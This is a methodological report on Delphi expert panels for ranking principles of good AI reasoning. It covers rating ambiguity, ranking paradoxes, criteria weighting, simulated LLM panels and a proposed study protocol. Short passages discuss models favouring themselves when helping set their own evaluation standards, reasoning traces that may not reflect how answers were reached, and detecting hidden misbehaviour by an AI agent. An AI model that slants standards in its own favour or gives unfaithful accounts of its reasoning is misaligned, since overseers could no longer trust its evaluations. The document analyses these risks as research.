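Panellists who work for AI companies could have reason to avoid ratings that embarrass their employers. In the risk study, they judged how responsible general-purpose AI developers are for each risk, and the panel as a whole gave these developers some of the highest ratings. An employee who privately agreed might have hesitated to say so, even anonymously, particularly if colleagues could recognise their comments.

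The author list is weak evidence that panellists from frontier AI companies felt some pressure to be cautious. Nine panellists said that they worked for such a company, but none of the listed affiliations appears to be one of the best-known developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. More than 30 authors describe themselves as independent. However, companies may have routine rules about signing outside papers, and nine people are few enough that none may have wanted to be an author. Even if pressure did keep some panellists from being named, this would not show that it affected their ratings.

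If those nine had all shaded their answers, this panel's medians would usually have changed little. The greater risk is that people who felt unable to speak freely never joined, which would leave the panel short of those who know the most about unreleased models. Separate panels of academics and company researchers, of the kind Okoli and Pawlowski recommend, would make shaded answers matter more, because company employees would determine the median of their own panel. Separate panels would also make a difference between the two groups easier to notice, though the facilitator couldn't tell from the ratings alone whether it came from pressure, loyalty or inside knowledge.

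## What does agreement that a principle is important show?

Suppose a panel gives a principle a median importance of 8 out of 9, nearly everyone is within a point of that, and nobody felt any pressure. The panellists may still not agree on why the principle deserves that rating, because "important" can mean several things and the rating scale doesn't distinguish between these meanings.

### Four meanings of "important"

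A panellist who calls a reasoning principle important may mean that breaking it disqualifies an answer. They may mean that it deserves a large weight in an overall score, where other strengths can make up for a failure. They may mean that models often break it, so developers should work on it. Or they may mean that answers following it are more likely to be right.

Take the principle that a model's confidence should match its evidence, and imagine a doctor rating it for a model that suggests drug doses.

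| Meaning | Rating out of 9 | The doctor's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking it disqualifies the answer | 3 | A correct, well-argued dose is still usable if the model sounds a little too sure |
| It deserves a large weight | 8 | Doctors use the stated confidence to decide which doses to check |
| Models often break it | 6 | Overconfident answers are common, but less so than a year ago |
| Following it predicts a right answer | 2 | A model that is 50% sure and right half the time follows the principle perfectly |

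A model's confidence can be some evidence of whether it is right, so the last row may look odd. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared the traces behind right and wrong answers, allowing for their length. On one set of puzzles, the traces behind wrong answers contained about 0.4 more hedging expressions per thousand characters. On another task, the difference was not statistically significant. Hedging can therefore be a sign that an answer is wrong, but a model that hedges whenever its evidence is weak is following the principle, even though many of those answers will be wrong.

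If the questionnaire asks only for "importance", as the 2023 survey of the 37 principles did, this doctor could reasonably answer anything from 2 to 8. Two panellists might both answer 8, one because they think overconfidence is dangerous and the other because they think it is common, and the facilitator would record agreement. When they saw the median, each would feel confirmed in a different belief. Two others who would give the same answers to all four questions in the table might still rate importance at 3 and 8.

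Other principles show the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 reasoning traces and found 24 that reached the right answer but contained an error. In eight, the model made the error while exploring an idea or repaired it before the conclusion. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the answer. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. If a panel decided that any error disqualifies an answer, evaluators would have to reject all 24. Panellists who only wanted errors to count heavily might be surprised to see their ratings used this way.

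Ratings based on how often models fail also go out of date fastest. A principle that today's models often break may need no attention in a year, even if breaking it would be just as harmful.

### Can agreement set a standard?

One view is that a panel's considered agreement is the best standard available when no fact settles the matter. This is the usual justification for relying on consensus in medicine. *Finding consensus on frailty assessment in acute care through Delphi method* describes consensus as useful where evidence is lacking or contradictory. Khodyakov and colleagues note that people often treat consensus as a kind of evidence to combine with other data.

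The case is in one respect stronger for reasoning principles, because no experiment can establish how much clarity should count against thoroughness, whereas more research may eventually settle how best to assess a frail patient. Somebody has to decide how to weight the principles, and counting them all equally is also a decision. A documented procedure involving many qualified people gives the result some legitimacy, since developers have more reason to accept it than a list written by a competitor. But that legitimacy is limited by who is on the panel. For example, patients who depend on a model's medical advice have had no say in a ranking by AI researchers.

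By contrast, the sociologist Christian Dayé argues that in the form of Delphi now most common, there is no good reason to interpret the convergence of a panel's answers over the rounds as consensus. He makes this argument in a 2018 history of the method, which traces how its inventors changed their idea of what it was for.

Experts in a Delphi study may agree on a result without believing it. Lalumera (2015), in *Overcoming Expert Disagreement In A Delphi Process*, discusses whether experts who disagree with an equally competent colleague should hold to their view, suspend judgement or move some way toward the colleague. If one is 80% sure of a claim and the other 20%, for example, both might settle on 50%. Lalumera thinks moderate movement of this kind best describes what happens in a Delphi study, but doubts that the experts' beliefs necessarily move. They may only *accept* the result,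 meaning they are willing to act on it as if it were true, which people can do for practical reasons even though belief is involuntary.

Lalumera's example is a study in which 12 experts estimated how common dementia is in 14 regions of the world. For one African region, a measure of their agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.80 after they had seen one another's estimates. An expert who still thought the evidence too thin could have wanted a shared figure because people with dementia might not get care without one. Less admirable motives, such as pleasing a sponsor, would have the same effect. Lalumera concludes that such a process is not guaranteed to produce knowledge.

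Acceptance is enough for many purposes. Standards committees, for example, regularly adopt rules that some members would have written differently. But if panellists merely accept a ranking, it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence of what they believe.

Panellists may also not have had a view to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that most people will agree that AI should "be helpful" or "respect autonomy", but that this agreement may not reflect any considered value. One suggested test is to word the same principle in two ways, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", and compare the answers. The paper treats these two statements as logically equivalent, which is debatable, since a model that withholds a fact may deceive nobody and still seem less than honest. Another test is to force a trade-off and see whether people's general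 statements predict their concrete choices. Experts have presumably thought harder about reasoning than most people have about AI's autonomy, but the principles on the 2023 list are just as easy to endorse.

Both views are partly right. Experts' agreement is a sensible basis for a standard that someone has to set anyway. It deserves more weight if the panellists can state what they agreed to, which a narrowing spread of ratings can't show.

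### The order depends on the list

Even if every panellist means the same thing by "important" and holds a firm view, the order of two principles in the combined ranking can depend on which others are on the list. Suppose five panellists rank three principles, and the facilitator adds up the ranks and puts the principle with the lowest total first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank from each of three panellists | 1 | 2 | 3 |
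| Rank from each of two panellists | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| **Total without C** | 7 | 8 | – |

B comes first with the lowest total, 8. If the facilitator removes C, which came last, A takes the lead with 7 points to B's 8, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Three of the five panellists preferred A all along. The other two prefer B and also rank C above A, so they place A two ranks below B when C is on the list, but only one rank below when it is removed.

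Let A be the principle about confidence, B the principle that each step follows from earlier ones, and C the principle that calculations are correct. A facilitator could reasonably merge B and C into a single principle that the reasoning contains no errors. All five panellists rank B and C next to each other, as we might expect with closely related items. Merging B and C puts A first, but B comes first if the facilitator keeps them separate. Splitting a bundled principle makes it clearer what panellists are rating, but it can move one of the parts to the top. In a ranking-type Delphi, panellists would then see that order in the next round, and some might follow it.

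Comparing principles two at a time by majority vote avoids the problem in this example, because A beats B by three votes to two whether or not C is on the list. But this method does not always produce a ranking. If one panellist ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more items, any rule that always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and never lets a third item affect the order of two others must copy one person's ranking.

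Rating each principle separately also avoids the arithmetic problem, since C's ratings don't affect the averages for A and B. But the ratings then cluster at the top of the scale, and overlap between principles becomes a problem again when someone uses the list to score answers.

### From a ranking to a score

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the common way of scoring an answer against a list of criteria. A model checks which criteria the answer meets and adds up their weights. In one example, two answers name the capital of France, and the incorrect one wins because it has a heading and a friendly closing, and each criterion counts equally. In another, an answer that makes a recommendation beats a more informative one because three overlapping criteria all reward that recommendation.

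A ranking alone doesn't fix the first example. Suppose the only criteria are correctness, a heading and a friendly closing, and the panel ranks them in that order. If an evaluator turns the ranks into weights of 3, 2 and 1, a correct answer with neither a heading nor a friendly closing gets 3 points, and so does an incorrect answer with both. For the correct answer to win, correctness needs more than half of the total weight, or the evaluator has to disqualify incorrect answers. The ranking would be the same in both cases, so the evaluator also needs to know whether the panel meant that correctness should carry the most weight or that it should be required.

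Yang and colleagues looked for better weights by having a language model compare the criteria two at a time and pick the one that mattered more for the question at hand. The model made each comparison in both orders, and a preference counted only if the two results matched. If too many comparisons contradicted one another, the model repeated them. The researchers tested the weights on six sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was already known. The table shows the average share of pairs in which the better answer got the higher score.

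| How the criteria were weighted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All equally | 73.0% |
| A model assigned all the weights at once | 73.2% |
| Correlated criteria counted for less | 74.7% |
| A model compared the criteria in pairs | 75.7% |

The choice of weights therefore matters, but not by much. A method that ignored importance and only reduced the weight of correlated criteria achieved more than half of the total gain. Assigning all the weights at once, which is the closest method to filling in a column of importance ratings, achieved almost no gain. Human experts may well assign weights better than GPT-4.1, the model used here, which is no longer among the strongest. The researchers also tuned two settings of the pairwise method for each test, which may slightly overstate its gain.

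This experiment used different weights for each question, whereas a Delphi panel would normally produce one ranking for all questions. If correct citations matter a great deal in a legal opinion and hardly at all in a geometry proof, a single ranking will be wrong for at least one of them.

### Inferring principles from people's choices

Researchers can also skip the questionnaire and infer what people value from the answers they choose. Inverse constitutional AI does this by starting with pairs of responses in which somebody preferred one to the other. As *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) explains, a language model proposes principles that could account for a preference, and an algorithm groups similar proposals. The model then checks each proposed principle against every pair to see whether it favours the chosen response, favours the rejected one or doesn't apply.

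In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested such principles on three collections of human preferences, using six combinations of models. They selected up to 30 principles at a time and used them to predict people's choices in held-out pairs. A language model given the list predicted 64.5% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple majority vote among the principles predicted 60.7%.

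These two ways of applying the same list agreed on only 73% of the pairs. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a list of principles can't serve as a decision rule by itself, because it doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. Different models also interpreted the principles differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed 73% of the time on which response it favoured, compared with about 81% for repeated judgements by the same model. After the researchers filtered the principles and worded them more carefully, agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78% of the pairs, and each predicted about 65% of people's choices.

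A Delphi panel's list would have the same gap. If the panel ranked confidence first and clarity second, that could mean that the better-calibrated answer always wins, or only that calibration is worth a few more points than clarity.

Inferred weights aren't necessarily a better guide to what people value than stated ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with the responses they rated highly, and found that the match depended on how the researchers measured each quality. People's stated priorities were related to how they perceived the responses, but most of the automatic text measures meant to stand in for those perceptions corresponded to them only weakly. If researchers measured calibration by counting hedging words, they might wrongly conclude that experts who call it important don't reward it, when the experts were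 judging calibration by something else.

People's choices can also reflect preferences that nobody would defend as a standard. The collections Clifford and colleagues used record which responses people liked, and people may like a confident answer that a specialist would reject. A ranking of reasoning principles is better compared with correct answers or with experts' verdicts on whole answers.

### Which features go with correct answers?

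Several studies have examined importance in the fourth sense by looking for features of reasoning traces that predict correct answers. In the most useful one, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science and used a language model to mark each of them in about 192,000 model traces. To compare models directly with people, they also collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems and 450 traces of models solving the same problems. The table shows how strongly three of the elements were present in these recordings and traces, on a scale from 0 to 2, adjusted for length.

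| Element | Models, correct | Models, incorrect | People, correct | People, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.94 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.02 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Judging overall progress | 1.06 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

When people reasoned coherently, they were much more likely to be right. Models were coherent almost regardless of whether they were right, perhaps because they produce consistent text by default. Whether a model checked its work distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones far better. An expert who learned to judge reasoning from people might therefore rank coherence above checking, and be wrong about which better predicts whether a model is right. That expert could still be right that an incoherent answer is worthless.

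However, features that predict whether an answer is correct are hard to turn into principles. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) fitted a statistical model to 500 traces from five open-weight models. A larger share of checking was associated with correct answers (a coefficient of +0.21), but moving straight from exploring an idea to checking it was associated with incorrect ones (−0.45). The principle "The model checks its work" is too general to capture this difference. In a similar analysis with 43 features, *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) found that the length of the trace was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer. This doesn't justify making brevity the top principle, since hard problems probably cause both long traces and mistakes.

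Research in this area generally has trouble separating cause from effect. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that speculative ideas were more common in failed traces than in successful ones and came later, on average 47% of the way through compared with 35%. This may be because models start to speculate after their first attempts fail. If so, speculation is a symptom of failure, and discouraging it would not help.

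Li and colleagues also told models to follow the reasoning patterns they had found in successful traces. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points for the five strongest of the 15 models they tested, but fell by 3.6 points for the five weakest. So a pattern associated with success may help only models that can follow it. For the less structured problems, the researchers had to define success by having one model compare the answer with another model's answer, which is a weaker test than an answer key.

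### What would show that a Delphi ranking predicts anything?

A Delphi ranking would have predictive value if scoring answers with weights based on it identified the better of two answers more often than scoring with equal weights. The researchers would have to fix the weights in advance and test them on questions not used in the study. For questions with an answer key, the better answer is the correct one. For other questions, experts from outside the panel would have to decide which answer is better overall without having seen the ranking, because otherwise they might just apply it.

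The panel's weights should beat equal weights, a method that only corrects for overlap, and the panel's own weights reassigned to the principles at random. If most random assignments did as well as the panel's, its ranking would contain no useful information. To show that the repeated rounds helped, the final weights would also have to beat the first-round weights, which the panel gave before seeing any feedback.

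Such a test needs a lot of data because the differences are likely to be small. Suppose the panel's weights and equal weights pick different answers in 10% of pairs, and the panel's weights are 2.6 percentage points more accurate, about the gain that Yang and colleagues found for pairwise comparisons. Researchers would need roughly 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the principles are as closely correlated as the qualities that Pathak and colleagues measured, changing the weights would change few choices, so a good ranking would be hard to tell from a bad one.

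A ranking could fail this test and still be a fair record of what experts think should disqualify an answer. To establish that, we would need evidence that experts reject answers that break the top principles, even when those answers are correct and otherwise excellent.

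## Can language models replace panellists or summarise their comments?

Language models could answer a Delphi study's questionnaires in place of human panellists, or summarise the panellists' comments. Simulated panels have estimated some checkable quantities well, but agreement among models is a poor guide to whether people would agree or whether the answer is right. If models only summarise comments, people still do the rating, though a slanted summary could influence their ratings.

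### Panels made up of models

The main appeal of a simulated panel is that it saves time and money. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) therefore had language models play every role, including the facilitator, which they call the mediator.

The five panellists are one model given five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each receives the same evidence and separately writes an estimate, a plausible range and a rationale. The rest follows an ordinary Delphi study, with the mediator summarising the numbers and arguments between rounds.

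Lorenz and Fritz designed the method for quantities nobody can measure, such as the probability that an attacker with a certain AI system would manage to write working malware. They tested it on similar quantities with known values, asking the panels to predict how often an AI agent would succeed at a set of cybersecurity tasks, given other agents' success rates. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, made predictions that correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for predicting the average of the other agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on one benchmark fell from 0.97 to −0.22.

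These results suggest that the models contained some knowledge of the subject. They don't show that the Delphi procedure helped, because the benchmark tests used a single round without feedback. Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds to compare simulated panels with human ones, with mixed results. Two human panels that estimated the risk of AI-assisted malware differed from each other by 16.6 points on average, while the GPT-5.1 panel was within 5.0 points of one of them. But for sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming, the simulated panels' medians were only about half the human experts' figure.

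A facilitator could use models to find unclear wording in a questionnaire on reasoning principles before sending it to people. In one case, the briefing for a question about ransomware gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 from those who do. Four of the five panellists in each simulated panel mistakenly multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. Their rationales revealed that the question was ambiguous, and after the researchers reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

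#### Questions with no known answer

In *PSI-Delphi*, a technical report from Kent State University, Khan and Prithula propose using simulated experts for problems where weights have to come from judgement, as ratings of importance do. In their example, Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 score six things that rules on AI in education should protect, including students, data and the reliability of knowledge. Each model must first restate the task and define its key terms, and the researchers exclude any model that gets these wrong. Each remaining model then receives the others' scores and justifications, without names, and the models revise their scores until the scores agree closely enough.

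The check on definitions would also suit human panellists, who can understand "faithful" or "important" very differently. But the procedure ends when three models agree, and their agreement doesn't show that the weights are good. Khan and Prithula recommend the method for early exploration and for testing how much a result depends on the weights, and say it is "not intended to replace human expertise".

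In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025), researchers at Google, tried combining human experts with a model. In a first test, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 95% of the conclusions of six published consensus studies and guidelines, on subjects such as insomnia and concussion. The researchers restricted it to evidence available at the time of each study, but the conclusions themselves may have been in its training data. It also agreed in direction with a new panel of six clinicians on 95% of 20 questions about insomnia, though its justifications lacked the clinicians' practical experience.

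Agreement in direction is easy to achieve when experts rate nearly every principle as important. In the 2023 survey of reasoning principles, 36 of the 37 had a median of at least 4 out of 5. A program that called every principle important without reading it would have agreed in direction with the experts on 97% of them. To produce a ranking, a model would have to reproduce the differences between principles, which is much harder.

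### Why five personas are not five experts

Giving a model a new persona changes its answers less than switching to another model. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. One round of the mediator's feedback reduced the difference between personas to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

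He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, found a similar pattern when models assigned labels. Four models labelled 825 remarks by tutors, for example as giving a hint or praising a student. Each model did this three times, once without a persona and once with each of two personas based on real experts. The researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

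κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of remarks that two annotators label the same way, and pₑ is the share we would expect if each of them handed out their usual mix of labels at random. If two annotators agree on 80% of remarks and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Kappa was about 0.68 to 0.90 for the same model with different personas, but only 0.48 to 0.64 for different models with the same persona.

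He and colleagues also tried to simulate the experts' discussions. They took 336 remarks that the two experts had initially labelled differently, gave each expert's label to a copy of GPT-4o, and had the two copies debate for up to ten rounds. The copies reached the experts' eventual agreed label in 47.6% of cases with personas and 52.1% without.

The similarity between personas matters because panellists who make the same mistakes add little to one another's estimates. If n panellists' errors are equally variable and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

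n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent panellists. Suppose the errors of five personas correlate at 0.8. The five are then worth 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2 independent panellists, and a thousand such personas would be worth only 1.25.

Disagreement between different models can be more useful than agreement between copies of one model, because it can show where human judgement is needed. He and colleagues, in their main experiment, had six models apply an early set of labelling instructions and looked for remarks on which they disagreed strongly. Two experts labelled a selection of these remarks and explained their choices, and a model revised the instructions accordingly. Models using the revised instructions matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that the experts had developed over six months.

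### When groups of models agree

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared groups of AI agents with records of 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason selection task. In this well-known puzzle, participants see cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The correct choice is the vowels and the odd numbers. For each participant, Shao created an agent that started with that person's answer. The agents then discussed the puzzle in groups, all using the same DeepSeek model in either chat or reasoning mode.

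Of the 45 human groups in which every person spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The figure was 85.2% for their simulated counterparts in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, so the models overstated consensus by 34 and 44 percentage points. A comparison based on people's submitted answers in 98 groups gave almost the same gaps.

Agreement also did not reliably indicate accuracy. Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept its logic the same. The table shows how often groups in reasoning mode reached full agreement.

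| | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Reworded puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% |

Shao tested how much of the agreement came from discussion by hiding the agents' messages from one another on the original puzzle. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on seeing the messages. Seeing them also raised the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer from 4.7% to 32%. In reasoning mode, full agreement fell only from 100% to 91%, because the copies mostly reached the same answer separately. A facilitator would be wrong to attribute their agreement to an exchange of arguments.

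Results may differ for ratings of importance. In a small exploratory test, agents replayed a classroom discussion among 20 people about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer. The agents converged less than the people had and held more firmly to their assigned opinions. The test had only five groups, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that we can't correct a simulated panel's results by assuming that models always agree too much.

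#### Gains from mixing models

Discussion can make groups of models more accurate if their members are different models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) formed groups of three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The groups estimated the number of discs in a jar, rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, looked for hidden misbehaviour by an AI agent, and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup.

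In all four tasks, the answer a group agreed on was more accurate on average than the mean of its three initial answers. The typical error for the jars fell from a factor of about 2.8 to 2.5. The football forecasts were about as accurate as prices on a real-money prediction market. For the jars, discussion helped more than seeing only the other models' numbers, whereas RAND's students had gained nothing from exchanging reasons.

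The researchers tested groups of three copies of the same model on the jars and the papers, and found no gain from discussion in either. In three of the four tasks, the best single model was more accurate than the mixed groups. But the best model varied from task to task, so a facilitator would not have known which one to choose. Using models from several developers is therefore the better choice for a simulated panel. However, the researchers told the models to seek consensus in these chats, and the tasks had a result or verdict to score against. It is also unclear whether stronger models would gain as much.

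### Summaries written by a model

When a model only summarises comments, people still do the rating. In the study of 272 AI risk experts, panellists saw an AI-generated summary above the original comments. One summary from the third round covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. It begins with experts who expect substantial to severe harm, then describes doubts about current safeguards, and later mentions panellists who think AI has no goals of its own. Its last sentence reduces the disagreement to two sides, those who consider the risk unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic" and those who consider it implausible. The experts who expect substantial to severe harm don't clearly belong to either side.

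Saeri and colleagues state that they reviewed and verified all content produced with language models. Such a review can easily miss a summary that gives a misleading picture of the panel even though each sentence is accurate.

A summary can favour some reasons by putting them first, quoting them while paraphrasing others, or attributing them to "multiple experts" instead of "one". Even a careful summary has to divide its space between arguments. Suppose 11 of 12 panellists write that a model's confidence should match its evidence because doctors rely on it, and one objects that a model could satisfy the principle by hedging everything. If each view gets space in proportion to its supporters, the objection almost disappears, even though it might be the only argument new to the panel. If each argument gets one sentence, the objection looks like the view of half the panel.

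Human facilitators can also slant summaries. A model that summarises the comments on every principle could slant all the summaries the same way, but a facilitator can easily have several models summarise the same comments and look for differences.

Showing the original comments lets panellists correct a bad summary, but only if they read the comments. The example summary has 12 comments beneath it, and the average panellist claimed expertise in about eight risks. If the other risks had as many comments, that panellist would have had to read nearly 100 in a round to check every summary. Panellists who read the summary first may also have read the comments with its version of the disagreement in mind. Original comments can reveal who wrote them, and a paraphrase is less likely to do so. Khan and Prithula avoid summarising reasons by passing on every justification unedited, but this is much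 easier with three models than with 272 people.

The risk study can't show how much the summaries affected anyone's ratings, because panellists received them together with histograms and the original comments. Lorenz and Fritz measured how far estimates converged after feedback from an AI mediator, but their panellists were models and the feedback also contained numbers. To isolate the effect of an AI-written summary on people, researchers would have to randomly assign human panellists to see the same comments with or without a summary.

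### Models helping to set their own standards

Letting models help rank reasoning principles is somewhat circular, because the ranking would be used to judge models. Training shapes how a model reasons and probably also what it rates as good reasoning. If a developer has rewarded a model for checking its work at length, the model may rank checking highly and score well on the resulting list. The developer might then train the next model to satisfy that list, which would reinforce the same preference. Faults that all current models share would be the hardest to notice. For example, the models' reasoning traces might rarely reflect how they reached their answers. If the models also gave this kind of faithfulness a low rank, their agreement would hide the problem.

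Summarising creates a milder version of this problem. The model has no vote, but it could present the case for a principle less favourably if models often break that principle than if they usually follow it.

The best reply is that a standard should be judged by how well it works, whoever proposed it. People wrote the rules of logic that we use to judge human reasoning, and we accept those rules because they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Researchers could test a simulated panel's ranking the same way as a human panel's, as long as no model helped to decide which answers are better. Lorenz and Fritz did this when they tested their panels on known success rates. Researchers could also check directly for favouritism by seeing whether a model's answers score higher relative to other models' answers under its own weights than under weights chosen by people.

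This reply works well if "important" means that following a principle makes a right answer more likely. It is much weaker if the panel has to decide which errors should disqualify an answer, because that decision can only be checked against the judgement of people who would use the answers. Models could still suggest principles for such a panel and point out ambiguous wording, but people should give the ratings.

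## How could a study be designed to limit these failures?

Human panellists can still drift toward a median, drop out, or agree on a word they each understand differently. Several variants of the Delphi method reduce some of these risks, but each has a drawback. A study of reasoning principles could combine their best features and also test whether AI safety researchers follow the group.

### Variants that look for disagreement

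The policy Delphi, which Turoff introduced in 1969, assumes that a policy question has no experts, only "informed advocates and referees". It aims to bring out the strongest opposing views, and the facilitator may choose a panel that is unlikely to reach consensus. Panellists rate the options and state the assumptions behind their positions. They then rate one another's arguments for importance and validity, and reconsider the options. In a 1970 study of American civil defence policy, panellists chose sides on disputed statements and developed the strongest arguments they could for the various positions.

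Turoff noticed that people with strong views often spend the second round assuming that their opponents have misunderstood the problem and that a few comments will correct them. They don't realise that the other side thinks it has a case until the third questionnaire arrives, and then they begin to argue carefully. This is a practitioner's observation rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that a two-round study may end just before the careful argument begins.

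The policy Delphi does not produce a ranking. Turoff warned against mistaking it for a way to make decisions, so somebody else would still have to rank the principles. It is also hard work, because the written material typically grows to five to ten times its original size by the second round. If that happened with 37 principles, panellists would have as much to read as if there were 185 to 370.

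A facilitator can also keep the ordinary procedure and report disagreement more fully. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, argue that a survey measures opinions people already have, whereas a Delphi questionnaire is designed to produce agreement. They see items that never reach consensus as signs of real disagreement among experts, and want researchers to report them as rigorously as the items that do. Their article is an editorial and doesn't test whether such reporting changes how readers use the results.

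Turoff describes Schneider's measure of disagreement between groups, which adds up the differences between the average ratings of every pair of groups. If academics, company researchers and government staff give a principle average ratings of 8, 7 and 4, the score is 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. If their averages are 7, 7 and 5, the score is 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. Sorting the principles by this score would show where the groups differ most, though a developer who wants a list to adopt may find this order less convenient than a ranking.

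#### Reasons without numbers

Another option is to share panellists' reasons and withhold their ratings, so that nobody can copy the median. But panellists then can't tell whether one colleague or half the panel raised an objection.

The way a facilitator arranges the comments can also reveal the ratings. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) advises grouping comments by the ratings they explain. This makes the comments easier to follow but may show where the majority stands. MacFarlane and Zierhut report that some researchers share only the comments of people who gave unusually high or low ratings. This hides the majority's position but can make extreme views look typical.

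A study that withheld the ratings would also lose marks on the appraisal tool in the RAND manual, a checklist of 16 questions for judging the quality of a Delphi study. A "no" to any of the four core questions should lower the overall grade by at least one level, for instance from high to moderate. One of these is whether panellists saw the group's response to each question alongside their own. Khodyakov and colleagues describe the grading scheme as advisory, and an appraiser would have good reason to depart from it here, because the ratings were withheld to reduce majority pressure.

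### A protocol for the 37 principles

The following protocol uses the principles that Hebenstreit and colleagues compiled in 2023. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but most of its steps address a problem observed in earlier studies.

#### Writing the questionnaire

The questionnaire should ask panellists whether breaking each principle would make them reject an otherwise good answer, and how much the principle should count in an overall score, rather than how important it is. How often models break a principle, and whether answers that follow it are more often correct, are factual matters that researchers can measure without a panel.

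For the question about weight, a 5 on the nine-point scale could mean "counts as much as the average principle on this list". The questionnaire would accept only sets of ratings that average about 5. Otherwise, most panellists would probably rate nearly every principle 8 or 9.

The facilitator should then split the bundled principles. "Plausible, logically valid, sound, consistent and coherent" would become five items, which alone raises the total from 37 to 41. Turoff gives the same advice for statements of the form "A and B are true", but would keep "if A, then B" together. He found that votes on policy items were very sensitive to wording, and recommended adding the reworded version as a new item. Panellists can then rate both versions, so readers can see whether the wording mattered.

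Panellists should be able to answer "no judgement". Khodyakov and colleagues advise against an "I do not know" option because experts can make a best guess and revise it later. Turoff always allowed people to abstain, which seems safer here. Someone who guesses only because an answer is required has little reason to defend the guess and will probably replace it with the panel's median in the next round.

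Each panellist should see the principles in a different random order. Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, tested the effect of order in the first round of a Delphi on surgery for oesophageal cancer. Half of the participants rated 38 outcomes that patients report themselves, such as quality of life, before 30 clinical outcomes, and the other half rated the clinical outcomes first. The typical patient called 65.8% of the patient-reported outcomes essential when they came first and 89.5% when they came last.

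Order also affected which items passed the threshold. Of the 68 items, 26% passed under one order but not the other among patients, and 29% did among professionals. Some of this is probably chance, since each group had only 31 to 59 people and an item near the threshold can easily fall on either side. Even so, a study that put all the ethics principles first might produce a different list from one that started with reasoning. Using a random order for each panellist spreads such effects evenly across the principles, but doesn't remove them. Each panellist should keep the same order in later rounds, so that a changed rating can't be due to a changed order.

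#### Between the rounds

The facilitator should deposit a time-stamped copy of the first-round ratings and the analysis plan in a public archive before anyone sees feedback. These are the only ratings that the panel's feedback can't have influenced. The archive should keep them sealed until the last round ends, because publishing them earlier would let panellists see the group's answers before they are supposed to.

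In later rounds, panellists should see their previous rating next to an empty box. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the box was already filled in with that rating.

The facilitator should keep every distinct objection in the feedback until the end, even if only one person holds it. Stating each argument once and briefly, however many panellists support it, would stop them from simply counting comments. The facilitator can paraphrase each objection to hide its author's style and ask the author to approve the paraphrase. The feedback should also leave out employers' names, since Nasa and colleagues warn that panellists who can see institutional affiliations may defer to authority even in an anonymous panel.

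#### Stopping and reporting

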